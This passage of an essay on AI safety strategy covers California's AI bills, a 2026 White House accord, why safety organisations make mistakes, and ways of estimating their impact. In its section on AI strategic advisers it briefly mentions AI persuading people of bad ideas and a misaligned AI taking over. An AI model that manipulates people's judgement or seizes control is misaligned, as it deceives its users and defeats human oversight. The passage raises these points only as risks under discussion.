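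On the same day, Newsom announced that he would take advice from several experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener used these ideas in SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, joined by another safety group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

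SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and provisions on liability for catastrophes.

Persistence may explain only part of this success. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and probably no expert group in that form. The first bill may also have made the second look moderate, as with a radical flank. But a lot else had changed by September 2025. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The EU had produced a code of practice with similar provisions. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so companies had reason to expect some state to act.

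The credit due to advocates depends on how likely a similar law was without them. If they never made it less likely, the chance that the law depended on their work is:

(chance with them − chance without them) / chance with them

Suppose the chance of such a law by the end of 2025 was 80% with the advocates. If it would have been 40% without them, there is a 50% chance that their work made the difference. If it would have been 70%, there is only about a 13% chance. Nobody knows what the chance would have been without them, and people who worked on the bill will tend to guess low. Any credit also has to be divided among all the advocates, the experts, Wiener and the companies that stopped resisting.

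Helping to pass the law didn't necessarily make AI much safer. The leading companies already published safety frameworks, so the law mainly makes it harder for them to stop and makes reluctant companies publish them too. The fight also helped convince parts of the industry that they needed to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive regulation, though they might have done this anyway.

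On the available evidence, the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 probably helped California pass a transparency law sooner than it otherwise would have. Claiming that they made a catastrophe less likely would require much more evidence.

### Did the same ideas reach Washington?

In December 2025 New York's governor signed a law similar to California's SB 53, after negotiating changes that brought the two closer. That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but in a later poll by the AI Policy Institute only 16% of voters wanted federal law to override them. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models.

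On 29 September 2026, two years after Newsom's veto, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, but they include the outside audits that California had dropped.

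Safety advocates had argued for such audits for years, which may explain the signing. The hacking incidents of that summer are at least as good an explanation, since they embarrassed the companies and gave the government a concrete reason to act only weeks beforehand. The two explanations could both be right, because a government that suddenly wants to act will often adopt a proposal that somebody has already written. MIRI gave this as one of its reasons for turning to policy in 2024, hoping that early groundwork would be useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed politicians.

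To find out whether that happened here, someone would have to trace how audits got into the accord, using drafts, meeting records and interviews with the officials who wrote it. It would also help to know what the companies would have offered without being asked. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, so it is too early to say whether the accord has changed how they test their models.

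## Why might able, well-meaning organisations choose badly?

Some of the disputed choices in AI safety were probably mistakes, though not all. Most of the people who made them were clever and sincerely worried about AI. There are at least three explanations for why they went wrong, and each calls for a different remedy. Wei Dai thinks people in general are bad at strategy. Richard Ngo blames incentives, which lead people to believe whatever lets them keep their money, status and influence. The third explanation is the structure of the field, where results come slowly, much of the work is secret, and organisations depend on a few funders and respected thinkers.

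### Are people just bad at strategy?

Dai's main evidence is that so few people objected to MIRI's plan to build a superintelligence. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he asks whether anyone had a full-time job working out how humanity should handle AI, and if so, why that person wasn't trying to talk MIRI out of its plan. At college he read Vernor Vinge's essay on the routes to superhuman intelligence and expected whole academic disciplines to study which route to take, but he now thinks he expected far too much of humanity.

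Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) argues that people are much worse at strategy than at technology. Engineers can test a chip and find out whether it works, but strategy gets little or no feedback from reality. People can therefore learn to build something dangerous long before they learn to judge whether to build it.

If Dai is right, we should expect mistakes in every direction, including ones that don't benefit the people who make them. The neglect of human intelligence augmentation fits, since nobody profited from ignoring it. Dai also thinks that each of Eliezer Yudkowsky's successive plans for building AI was seriously wrong, although he ranks Yudkowsky in at least the top 1% of humanity for changing his mind. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a researcher who had worked towards the task AI suggested that Dai was mistaking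 commitment for overconfidence, because nobody can work seriously on more than one or two plans at once.

Dai's explanation fits almost any mistake, so it doesn't help predict which organisation will make the next one. It can also be wrong when people lack power rather than skill. A comment on Dai's 2026 post notes that many people already think building superintelligence now is unwise, but they can't coordinate the rest of the world.

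### Incentives and convenient beliefs

Ngo argues that many guesses about what would happen without a project are plausible, so people in the field can easily settle on one that supports the job they already want. An extreme case is "jumping down the slippery slope", which means helping to cause an outcome because it seems inevitable. Colleagues could have challenged such reasoning, but Ngo thinks they were too afraid to criticise powerful people.

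Ngo's evidence includes his own behaviour. In *What just happened?*, he says he recently found that he had voted strongly against a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT that questioned the community's attitude to AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. In September 2026 he added that fear of displeasing executives had governed many of his actions while he worked there. He also says that when the board fired Sam Altman, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they feared losing their influence.

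Ngo wrote this after Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Ngo protested by giving up his membership of Constellation, whose offices house Redwood Research, METR and other safety groups. He had found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's earlier years at the company, and he expects the appointment mainly to help OpenAI deflect criticism. If Christiano openly criticises the company while on the board, Ngo's explanation will look weaker.

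If incentives are to blame, we would expect organisations' mistakes to tend to bring them money, prestige and access. We would also expect people to find a new argument when an old one fails, and carry on as before. Ngo sees this in safety researchers who said language models were safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning, then used reinforcement learning on the language models. But a sincere person could have done both, since adjusting a language model with human ratings is very different from training an agent from scratch.

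It is too easy to dismiss any argument as a rationalisation, and Ngo admits that it is hard to know why a particular person accepted an argument. People may also have had reasons for keeping quiet. Grace reports, for example, that Scott Alexander argued that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful AI companies. Someone who believed this could stay silent without deceiving themselves, even if they were wrong.

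### How the field is organised

An organisation with good judgement and honest motives can still go wrong because nobody tells it that its plan is failing. Secrecy makes this more likely. MIRI's confidential research had few outside reviewers, and Ngo says many people kept quiet about misbehaviour at OpenAI because they had agreed not to disparage the company. Dependence on funders has a similar effect, since a group that gets most of its budget from one donor has an obvious reason not to call that donor's strategy a mistake.

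Deference can spread a mistake even when nobody is afraid to speak. The commenter on *What just happened?* who criticised the rush into AI control blames a lack of leadership. In his view, the most respected people don't want to plan for everyone else, so junior people copy them. He imagines merging about ten safety groups under one boss, who would move staff between projects and decide how hostile to be towards AI companies. He isn't sure this would be better. The merger would end the copying, but one bad decision would commit most of the field to the same mistake.

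The three explanations make different predictions.

| Question | Poor strategic skill | Incentives | Structure of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way do mistakes go? | Every way | Towards money, status and access | Towards what leading thinkers and funders believe |
| Who makes fewer? | Rare people with unusual skill | People with little to gain or lose | Groups with quick feedback and outside critics |
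| Would new staff help? | Only if they were better strategists | Yes, if their interests differed | Not much, unless their situation changed too |

No single explanation fits every case. MIRI's researchers could have earned far more elsewhere, so money is a poor explanation for their plan, though the appeal of personally saving the world may have played a part. Incentives better explain why safety researchers at AI companies kept finding reasons to work on products. The rush of junior researchers into AI control looks more like deference.

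Lack of feedback may be the most basic cause, because it stops people from improving and lets convenient beliefs survive. But feedback isn't always enough, as the Indian textile mills showed.

### Does restraint pay?

If incentives are the problem, telling people to have more integrity may not work. Jan Kulveit made this objection to Ngo, pointing to how little credit his own group, ACS, got for holding back its ideas.

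Kulveit also questioned one of Ngo's examples of integrity, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about the risks of AI. Kulveit argued that if Kokotajlo had had even more integrity and foresight, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Ngo's readers also pay attention to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. If a community admires only people who leave AI companies, its members have a reason to join one first.

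John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed with Kulveit's facts but said the objection was "missing a mood". He said he could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities, but would much rather not die. He argued that losing staff and funding is obviously the better choice for anyone who keeps in mind that faster AI progress could kill everyone. He accepted that a risky tradeoff may sometimes make sense, but thought that someone who starts weighing it without that feeling is probably looking for an excuse.

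Kulveit replied that most people can't keep this up. Their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, without them ever deciding to help kill everyone for money. Intelligent people just produce cleverer justifications. Those who do resist often let their fear of doom overrule everything else they want, which he considers unhealthy and bad for research. He would rather change the incentives than ask for self-sacrifice.

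Wentworth accepted that this describes most people. He himself treats the pull of status as a trap, because he thinks following it leads to conformity and, in the long run, less power. He believes people could in principle be told this and learn it, but usually have to learn it the hard way.

Kulveit has the better argument about the field as a whole, because a community of thousands can't depend on everyone having Wentworth's habits. Ngo, though, is addressing only leaders and small groups. He doesn't recommend Kokotajlo's route. He thinks that almost all the value of their time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with adversaries, and that most safety people there got worse at this.

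Rewarding restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One commenter suggested publishing a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. If somebody else later has the same idea, the organisation that published the hash can release the document to prove that it had the idea first. Another commenter had considered this but thought that showing the idea was good would take too much work, perhaps including experiments, for something nobody intended to use. People could also publish hashes of hundreds of guesses and reveal only the successful ones.

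A third suggestion was to penalise harmful work, much as a government taxes pollution. That requires an estimate of the harm, and experts disagree widely about how much RLHF, for example, sped up AI. A simpler option is for funders to steadily support promising groups even when they publish little, but outsiders can't easily tell a group that is holding back its results from one that has run out of ideas.

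### When anyone can act alone

Organisations can do harm together even if each has good judgement, honest motives and plenty of information. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but each may misjudge the effects. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one group wrongly judges it beneficial and goes ahead.

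If there are N groups and each has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking the action good, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. With ten groups, the chance rises to 89%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one person's misjudgement to introduce them.

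The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when everyone has to take part. Suppose five AI companies must all agree to a beneficial pause, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The pause then has a 67% chance of failing.

These figures depend on the groups making independent errors. If the groups read the same essays and ask the same friends for advice, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and extra groups will add less risk. But the groups will also be worse at catching one another's mistakes. The next table gives the chance that a harmful action goes ahead when each of five groups has a 20% chance of error.

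| How the groups judge | Any group can act alone | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 6% |
| All alike half the time, otherwise independently | 44% | 13% |
| Always all alike | 20% | 20% |

Consulting others before acting is therefore a strong remedy, but only to the extent that they think independently. For AI safety groups, this means asking people outside their usual circle. Where a vote isn't practical, each group can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true benefits of possible actions and the errors in judging them both average zero and vary by one unit. If four groups could act, each should do so only if the action seems at least one unit better than doing nothing.

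Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the next year settled on guidelines.

The main objection is that people who act against their colleagues' judgement are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of such people better than their failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg.

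Who gets a vote matters for AI too, because a vote among companies that can train the largest models would leave out everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build.

Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their advice can do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. If Ngo is right, public criticism of AI companies is one such case. A group should consult widely before publishing a technique that could speed up AI, because publication can't be undone, but it has much less reason to wait for a majority to agree before criticising an ally.

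### Rules against calculation

Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to the reasoning of an investor who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. The investor's plan could work, but it depends on guessing what many other people will do, and most investors who try it fool themselves. Ngo would rather people followed simple principles that they would want others to follow too.

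Simple rules are easier for outsiders to check. Ngo compares two ways a worried employee might oppose an AI company. One is to resign, which is a single act that everyone can see. The other is to stay on the payroll, refuse to work, argue for change inside the company and give away the salary. Outsiders can't easily check most of that, and the employee can quietly drop the difficult parts.

However, people can choose convenient rules just as they choose convenient forecasts. Two honest people may disagree about whether honesty only forbids lying or also requires volunteering every important fact. Rules still have some advantage, because breaking one that a community has adopted attracts attention. A calculation, by contrast, can change whenever the evidence does, and nobody can tell whether the evidence was the real reason for the change.

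Companies can also write rules that leave the hard judgements to themselves. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The promise would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have to estimate its own rival's chances. The reply suggests that the leading companies should have agreed on one set of tests, run independently, with a score at which all of them would stop training more capable models.

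A strict rule may also forbid something useful. Sam Marks of Anthropic compares some safety staff to First World War engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army to fight. Ngo likes the analogy but extends it, imagining that people who feared the war had gone to work for arms makers in 1905 and made weapons so accurate that they attracted huge investment. Others would have followed them, and soon nobody could have told who was still trying to prevent the war.

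Marks uses a check that falls between a rule and a calculation. He asks whether he would be glad for every AI company to have his research. If he would, he probably isn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, which may be a bad sign, though some of the work is routine or involves company secrets. The check can't detect research that would speed up every company equally.

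Fixed rules are most useful when the temptation is large and the harm permanent, as when someone is offered a high salary to work on more capable models. They help much less when a funder is choosing between two harmless projects, because that choice depends on comparing the likely benefits.

### Could AI help people to think strategically?

If people are bad at strategy, they could ask AI for help. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai says he would prefer to pause AI development but thinks good strategic advice from AI would help a lot if a pause proved impossible. He focuses on grand strategy, the choice of the highest-level goals, because AI companies will probably make their models better at concrete tasks anyway. A donor with $1 billion, for example, might begin by asking the AI, "What questions should I be asking you?"

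*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggests that an AI good enough at strategy might conclude that it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself, and help persuade people to pause. Dai thinks this is more promising than having AI refuse to do research on improving itself, since companies could probably train it not to refuse.

He also sees several ways the idea could fail. Developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with quick feedback, and long-term strategy provides little of either. AI may therefore become much better at technology than at strategy, the same imbalance humans have. It might also make strategy worse if it becomes good at defending bad ideas or at convincing people that their own bad ideas are good. Finally, being better at strategy would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

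Incentives are a problem for AI advisers too. A commenter on Dai's post worries that companies will train their models until the models stop giving accurate warnings about the risks of more capable AI. Different users may also get different advice, and Dai wonders what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, tells Musk about philosophy. Independent audits could give people more reason to trust an adviser, but somebody would have to set them up, and leaders might still not seek or accept advice.

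A more modest option is to build tools that help groups find missing arguments and compare plans. This is less risky than relying on an AI strategist because people still make the decision, but they can ignore any objection that threatens their funding or status.

Researchers could test such a tool on past decisions. They could give it the documents that Open Philanthropy had in 2017 and check whether it flagged the risk that the grant to OpenAI might speed up AI development. Current models were probably trained on text about what happened next, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the grant.

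## Can an organisation's effect on existential risk be put into numbers?

GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, estimates that the money it directed in 2025 will save about 86,000 lives. Such estimates rely on trials, which are impossible for existential risk. People who evaluate AI safety organisations have instead counted the research a programme leads to, asked experts to compare grants, estimated the fall in risk directly, and forecast whether anyone will use an organisation's work.

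### Counting years of research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned models of programmes that bring students into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures their benefit in *quality-adjusted research years*, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. The model adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

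QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫ (h × r × p × d × k) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60

Here *s* compares the person's job with a research scientist's (a professor counts as 10, an engineer or PhD student as 0.1) and *a* is their ability. The other factors, which can change over a career, are the amount of research done (*h*), its relevance to safety (*r*), productivity (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance that the person still works in AI (*k*). The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

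Suppose, for example, that a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years and could then work for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and without the programme none would work on anything relevant to safety. Before any discounts are applied, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

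The full model gave these results, with two ways of funding researchers directly for comparison.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One outstanding scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One outstanding PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
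| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

A reader asked how one scientist could do 84 years' worth of research in a year. The model assumes that this scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these two weights gives 100, and small discounts reduce that to 84, so the result depends almost entirely on two numbers that somebody chose.

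The weights for relevance affect the estimates most. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that a programme's estimated impact could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of which topics matter.

People also disagree about the discount for later work. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, because young fields grow fast and early researchers shape them. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now is worth 0.17 of a year today. Others think the best safety work needs more advanced models, as Paul Christiano did when he defended early progress. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, the same future year is worth 4.3 years today, about 26 times the discounted value.

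Allowing for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI cut the stipends' score from 18,000 to 340. It also cut the other programmes' scores by factors of about 20 to 70, but the ranking stayed the same. So the method is better for comparing similar programmes than for estimating how much good any of them does.

Even the comparison depends on guesswork. Most of the inputs were first guesses, later adjusted for consistency, and the Atlas Fellowship's organisers were too busy to discuss theirs. The model also counts only technical research, so a group that gets a law passed would score nothing. Research with little relevance to safety counts as zero even if it speeds up dangerous AI.

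### Comparing organisations by judgement

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, wanted to know whether GiveWell's approach could work for organisations that try to protect the long-term future. His *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) lists the questions he would have to answer to quantify each one's impact. He didn't calculate the estimates, because he would have had to resolve the remaining uncertainties for every organisation and then convert their very different results into a common unit.

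His notes show that he soon ran out of evidence. He read testimony that staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had given to Congress. He found it thoughtful but couldn't tell whether it had affected policy. He also sorted researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by whether he valued their work, and put about 5 in the good group, 4 in the uncertain one and 14 in the bad one. He reports that commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective".

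The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, already had a numerical model of its own impact. Based on that model, it was about 95% confident that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety. When Sempere put his own inputs into the model, the figure fell to about 50%. He still thought the case for such work was fairly solid, but he no longer trusted the 95%.

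Sempere also checked his own earlier reviews for errors. He counted two significant mistakes in a review of 24 grants, and significant errors in at least three of the ten evaluations in another.

The next year, Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) had six researchers compare nine grants that were old enough to have produced some results. They estimated how much more valuable one grant had turned out to be than another, so they didn't have to estimate how much any grant reduced existential risk.

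Each researcher was meant to do this in two ways, though one used only the first. In the first, they viewed pairs of grants in an app and entered the ratio between the two. In the second, they filled in a tree, comparing similar grants with one another and finally with a year of Christiano's work. They mostly gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer.

In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap, as if the researcher had valued it at 10 to 100 units and then, within the hour, at 500 to 1,000. The two ranges can't both be right, and if people contradict themselves this badly, a single estimate from one expert deserves little trust.

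About a month later, most of the group discussed the nine grants for an hour, and everyone estimated again, this time by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants. These are the final ranges for a $429,770 grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI by the group now called GovAI.

| Researcher | Range after discussion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 |
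| 3 | −16 to 54 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 |
| 5 (an 80% range) | 23 to 233 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 |

Sempere describes the final estimates as mostly in agreement, and all six ranges overlap between 48 and 54. But very wide ranges overlap easily. The top of the first researcher's range is 10,000 times the bottom, and the third researcher thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere still thought the ranges were generally too narrow.

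Before the discussion, many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant, and one attributed 71% to the Oxford grant. Most also considered a group of the grants almost worthless. If they were right, a funder gains a great deal by picking out the best grant, so it is especially unfortunate that their estimates were so unstable.

The participants' later agreement may have come from shared knowledge or from social pressure, and Sempere treats it as only a weak sign of accuracy. The participants had also all read a briefing that included some of his opinions. A second group working separately would be a better test. This would take fairly little time, since the whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant.

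### Estimating the fall in risk directly

For important decisions, Sempere prefers to write out an organisation's path to impact and put a probability on each step. He tried this on GovAI, whose former head had gone to work on long-term strategy at DeepMind. He supposed a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that, if someone does, it happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it happens in Britain, DeepMind builds it. He guessed that in that case GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

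He reported that this reduces existential risk by 8.1 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. The inputs actually give twice that:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 16 basis points

He seems to have multiplied by the 50% starting chance as well. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 52 basis points, but those ranges give an average of about 5 basis points, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. As published, his estimate rose sixfold when he allowed for uncertainty. With the arithmetic corrected, it fell by about two thirds, partly because he had become less confident that GovAI could make a 5-point difference.

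These slips are also an argument for his method, because anyone can find them. An expert's feeling that a grant was worth 71 units includes no arithmetic to check. The 5-point improvement itself is a harder problem. Sempere based it mostly on one person's job at DeepMind, and he thought a better estimate could be anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5.

Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, made similar estimates in a discussion of Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023). He measured impact in *microdooms*, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A campaign for a law on training the largest AI models might have a 4% chance of success, and the law might lower the risk by 1 percentage point, so the campaign's expected effect would be 400 microdooms. He put a year of research by an average graduate of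 the MATS training programme at about 1.6.

Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing. He pointed out that a badly designed law might raise the risk by 5 points instead. The same campaign would then be worth minus 2,000 microdooms, so an evaluator would first need to find out whether the law would help at all. A rough estimate is useful if it helps an evaluator decide what to investigate, even when the total is too unreliable to believe.

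In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which he had written some years earlier, Sempere estimated that the whole AI safety community had reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He divided the cost of the community's work by that reduction and got a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a factor of almost 700. SoGive, which commissioned his work, thought the community might be smaller than he assumed and might have reduced risk by more.

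Sempere's range covers only positive effects, but he also conceded that the community might have a negative effect, since it had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

He suggested using such figures as rough filters. A donor should be eager to fund anything that reduces the risk by a basis point for about $5.4 million, the cost per point if existing funds were just enough to remove all the risk. The donor should refuse to pay more than roughly $3 billion per point, because even a vast worldwide effort couldn't solve the problem at that price. Since the upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, and most of his range for ordinary safety research lies in between, the filters may rule out an absurd proposal but won't help much in choosing between two sensible ones.

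### Forecasting who will use the work

Forecasts about the next few years have the advantage that people can eventually check them. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026) used the company's AI forecaster to estimate how likely each of 18 AI safety proposals seeking money in July 2026 was to succeed if a donor gave none, part, or all of the money it still needed. The 54 forecasts cost $57.

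FutureSearch defined success as uptake. By the end of 2028, a named outside body had to take a costly action on the public record that relied on the organisation's new work. It chose uptake because impact is hard to measure and people disagree about what counts, whereas use by an influential outsider suggests that somebody finds the work valuable. Passing citations and attention on social media didn't count.

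The definition was general enough to cover most proposals, but each needed its own version of it. Here are six of the 18.

| Organisation | What would count | Money sought | Chance with nothing | Chance with full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US, or the European Parliament, sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or formally cites its method for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
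| Transluce | Two leading labs or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

The gap between the last two columns is more useful to a donor than the chance of success. The Tarbell Center will probably succeed whether or not this donor gives, partly because other donors may step in. Fully funding all 18 proposals would cost $15.8 million, and the forecasts imply about 8.5 successes with that funding, compared with 5.9 if the donor gives nothing. That is roughly $6 million per extra success, assuming the grants don't affect one another.

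But gain per dollar doesn't show which organisation is the better use of money, because one success can be worth far more than another. AI Safety Camp gains 10 percentage points for $50,000 and ControlAI gains 31 for $1 million, so the camp gains more than six times as much per dollar. However, success for the camp means having two projects adopted, which is a very different result from persuading dozens more parliamentarians, as ControlAI aims to do.

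Measuring uptake also misses work that people use without saying so. Anthropic mentioned a Transluce tool in its report on Claude 4, and Transluce says many others use it, but private use wouldn't count. Theoretical research may need more than two years to find users. FutureSearch left out some projects, such as a community space and an awareness-raising show, because the question didn't suit them. Uptake isn't necessarily good, either, as companies adopted RLHF enthusiastically and people in the field still argue about whether that made the world safer.

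If funders relied on this measure, organisations would have good reason to game it. They could propose easy targets, ask friends at other safety groups to adopt their work, or collect signatures from politicians who will never do anything more. ControlAI claimed more than 155 supporters in the British and Canadian parliaments, but FutureSearch put the number who met its rules at 120 to 130. Funders could make gaming harder by having someone else set the target and asking the outside body what it would have done without the work.

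FutureSearch compared its forecaster with an ordinary AI agent on three proposals. Their estimates for Transluce without the donation were close, at 21% and 25%. For ControlAI, the agent's estimate was 55% and the forecaster's was 39%, because the agent relied on the organisation's own count of supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, the agent's estimate was 28% and the forecaster's was 11%, because the agent found favourable evidence that the forecaster had missed, including the lab's chief executive's seat on an EU scientific panel. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that full funding was supposed to add.

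The company, which sells the forecaster, says it beats ordinary agents on thousands of other questions. At the end of 2028 people will be able to check whether events the forecaster rated at 40% happened about 40% of the time. They won't be able to check the gain from a donation this way, because they will see what each organisation did with the money or without it, but not both. Testing the gain would take many similar proposals and a funder willing to choose among them by lottery.

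### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Donors have often asked why nobody publishes tested, comparable estimates for AI safety charities. An obvious reason is that results take too long to appear and are too hard to see. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, replied in the 2023 discussion that projects have earlier steps that give good feedback. For example, his own group can test how well it finds a known virus in sequencing data. His critic accepted this, but pointed out that estimating how much better detection lowers the risk of extinction still takes a series of guesses.

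Estimates also go out of date quickly. In a reply to Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before moving to Open Philanthropy, said she understood that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. An AI safety research topic can come into fashion and go out of it in less time. A group that works with one political party can lose most of its expected value in an election.

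Demand for an evaluator is weak too. GiveWell serves many small donors, while most AI safety money comes from a few funders who do their own research. Austin Chen, who founded the donation platform Manifund, argued that these funders gain little by publishing their research and expose themselves to criticism if they do. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year, but according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, many of its recommendations aren't public.

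Few people want to evaluate AI safety organisations. Those with the skills usually prefer to make grants or do research themselves, and because the field is small, an evaluator has to publish criticism of friends and possible employers. A writer known as Larks reviewed these organisations every year until 2021. He stopped because the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful task, and he couldn't tell how many people they helped, though some donors told him, sometimes years later, that they had been useful.

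Several people have tried to fill the gap since then. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes about 20 hours of work at Manifund. Its author sorted organisations by whether they tried to stop companies from releasing unsafe models or to make the models safer. This left six groups that worked on the dangers of superintelligence and were openly seeking donations, but the author was unsure how to rank them.

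In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) chose to assess videos because the data were the easiest to collect. They multiplied the minutes watched by three scores, for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how much the evaluator agreed with that message, and then divided by cost. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

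Michaël Trazzi, who had asked for an AI safety GiveWell a week earlier, was one of the video makers they rated, and he scored 18. He replied that they had undercounted his viewing by a factor of about ten and overstated his costs, and that the correct score was 389. Marcus Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the higher costs, arguing that Trazzi's weeks of unpaid work should count. If Trazzi is right about the viewing and Abramovitch about the costs, the score is about 120. They also disagreed about the quality scores, which data cannot settle.

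If the figure for an easily counted output can change from 18 to 389 in a day, figures for research or lobbying will be even less reliable. But Trazzi could find the errors only because the figures were public, which is a reason to publish such estimates. In April 2026 Chen said Manifund had no more evaluations of this kind in progress.

A newer project, grantmaking.ai, leaves more of the judgement to its users. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of AI safety projects, with their funding needs and comments from experienced reviewers. In summer 2026 the site opened a $1 million round of small grants, with three named reviewers and mostly public applications. It also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) worried that reviewers would follow the first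 few opinions or the most famous names, and suggested collecting their views privately first. Brooks said his team had considered hiding scores but decided against it for that round, and acknowledged that the site could turn into a popularity contest.

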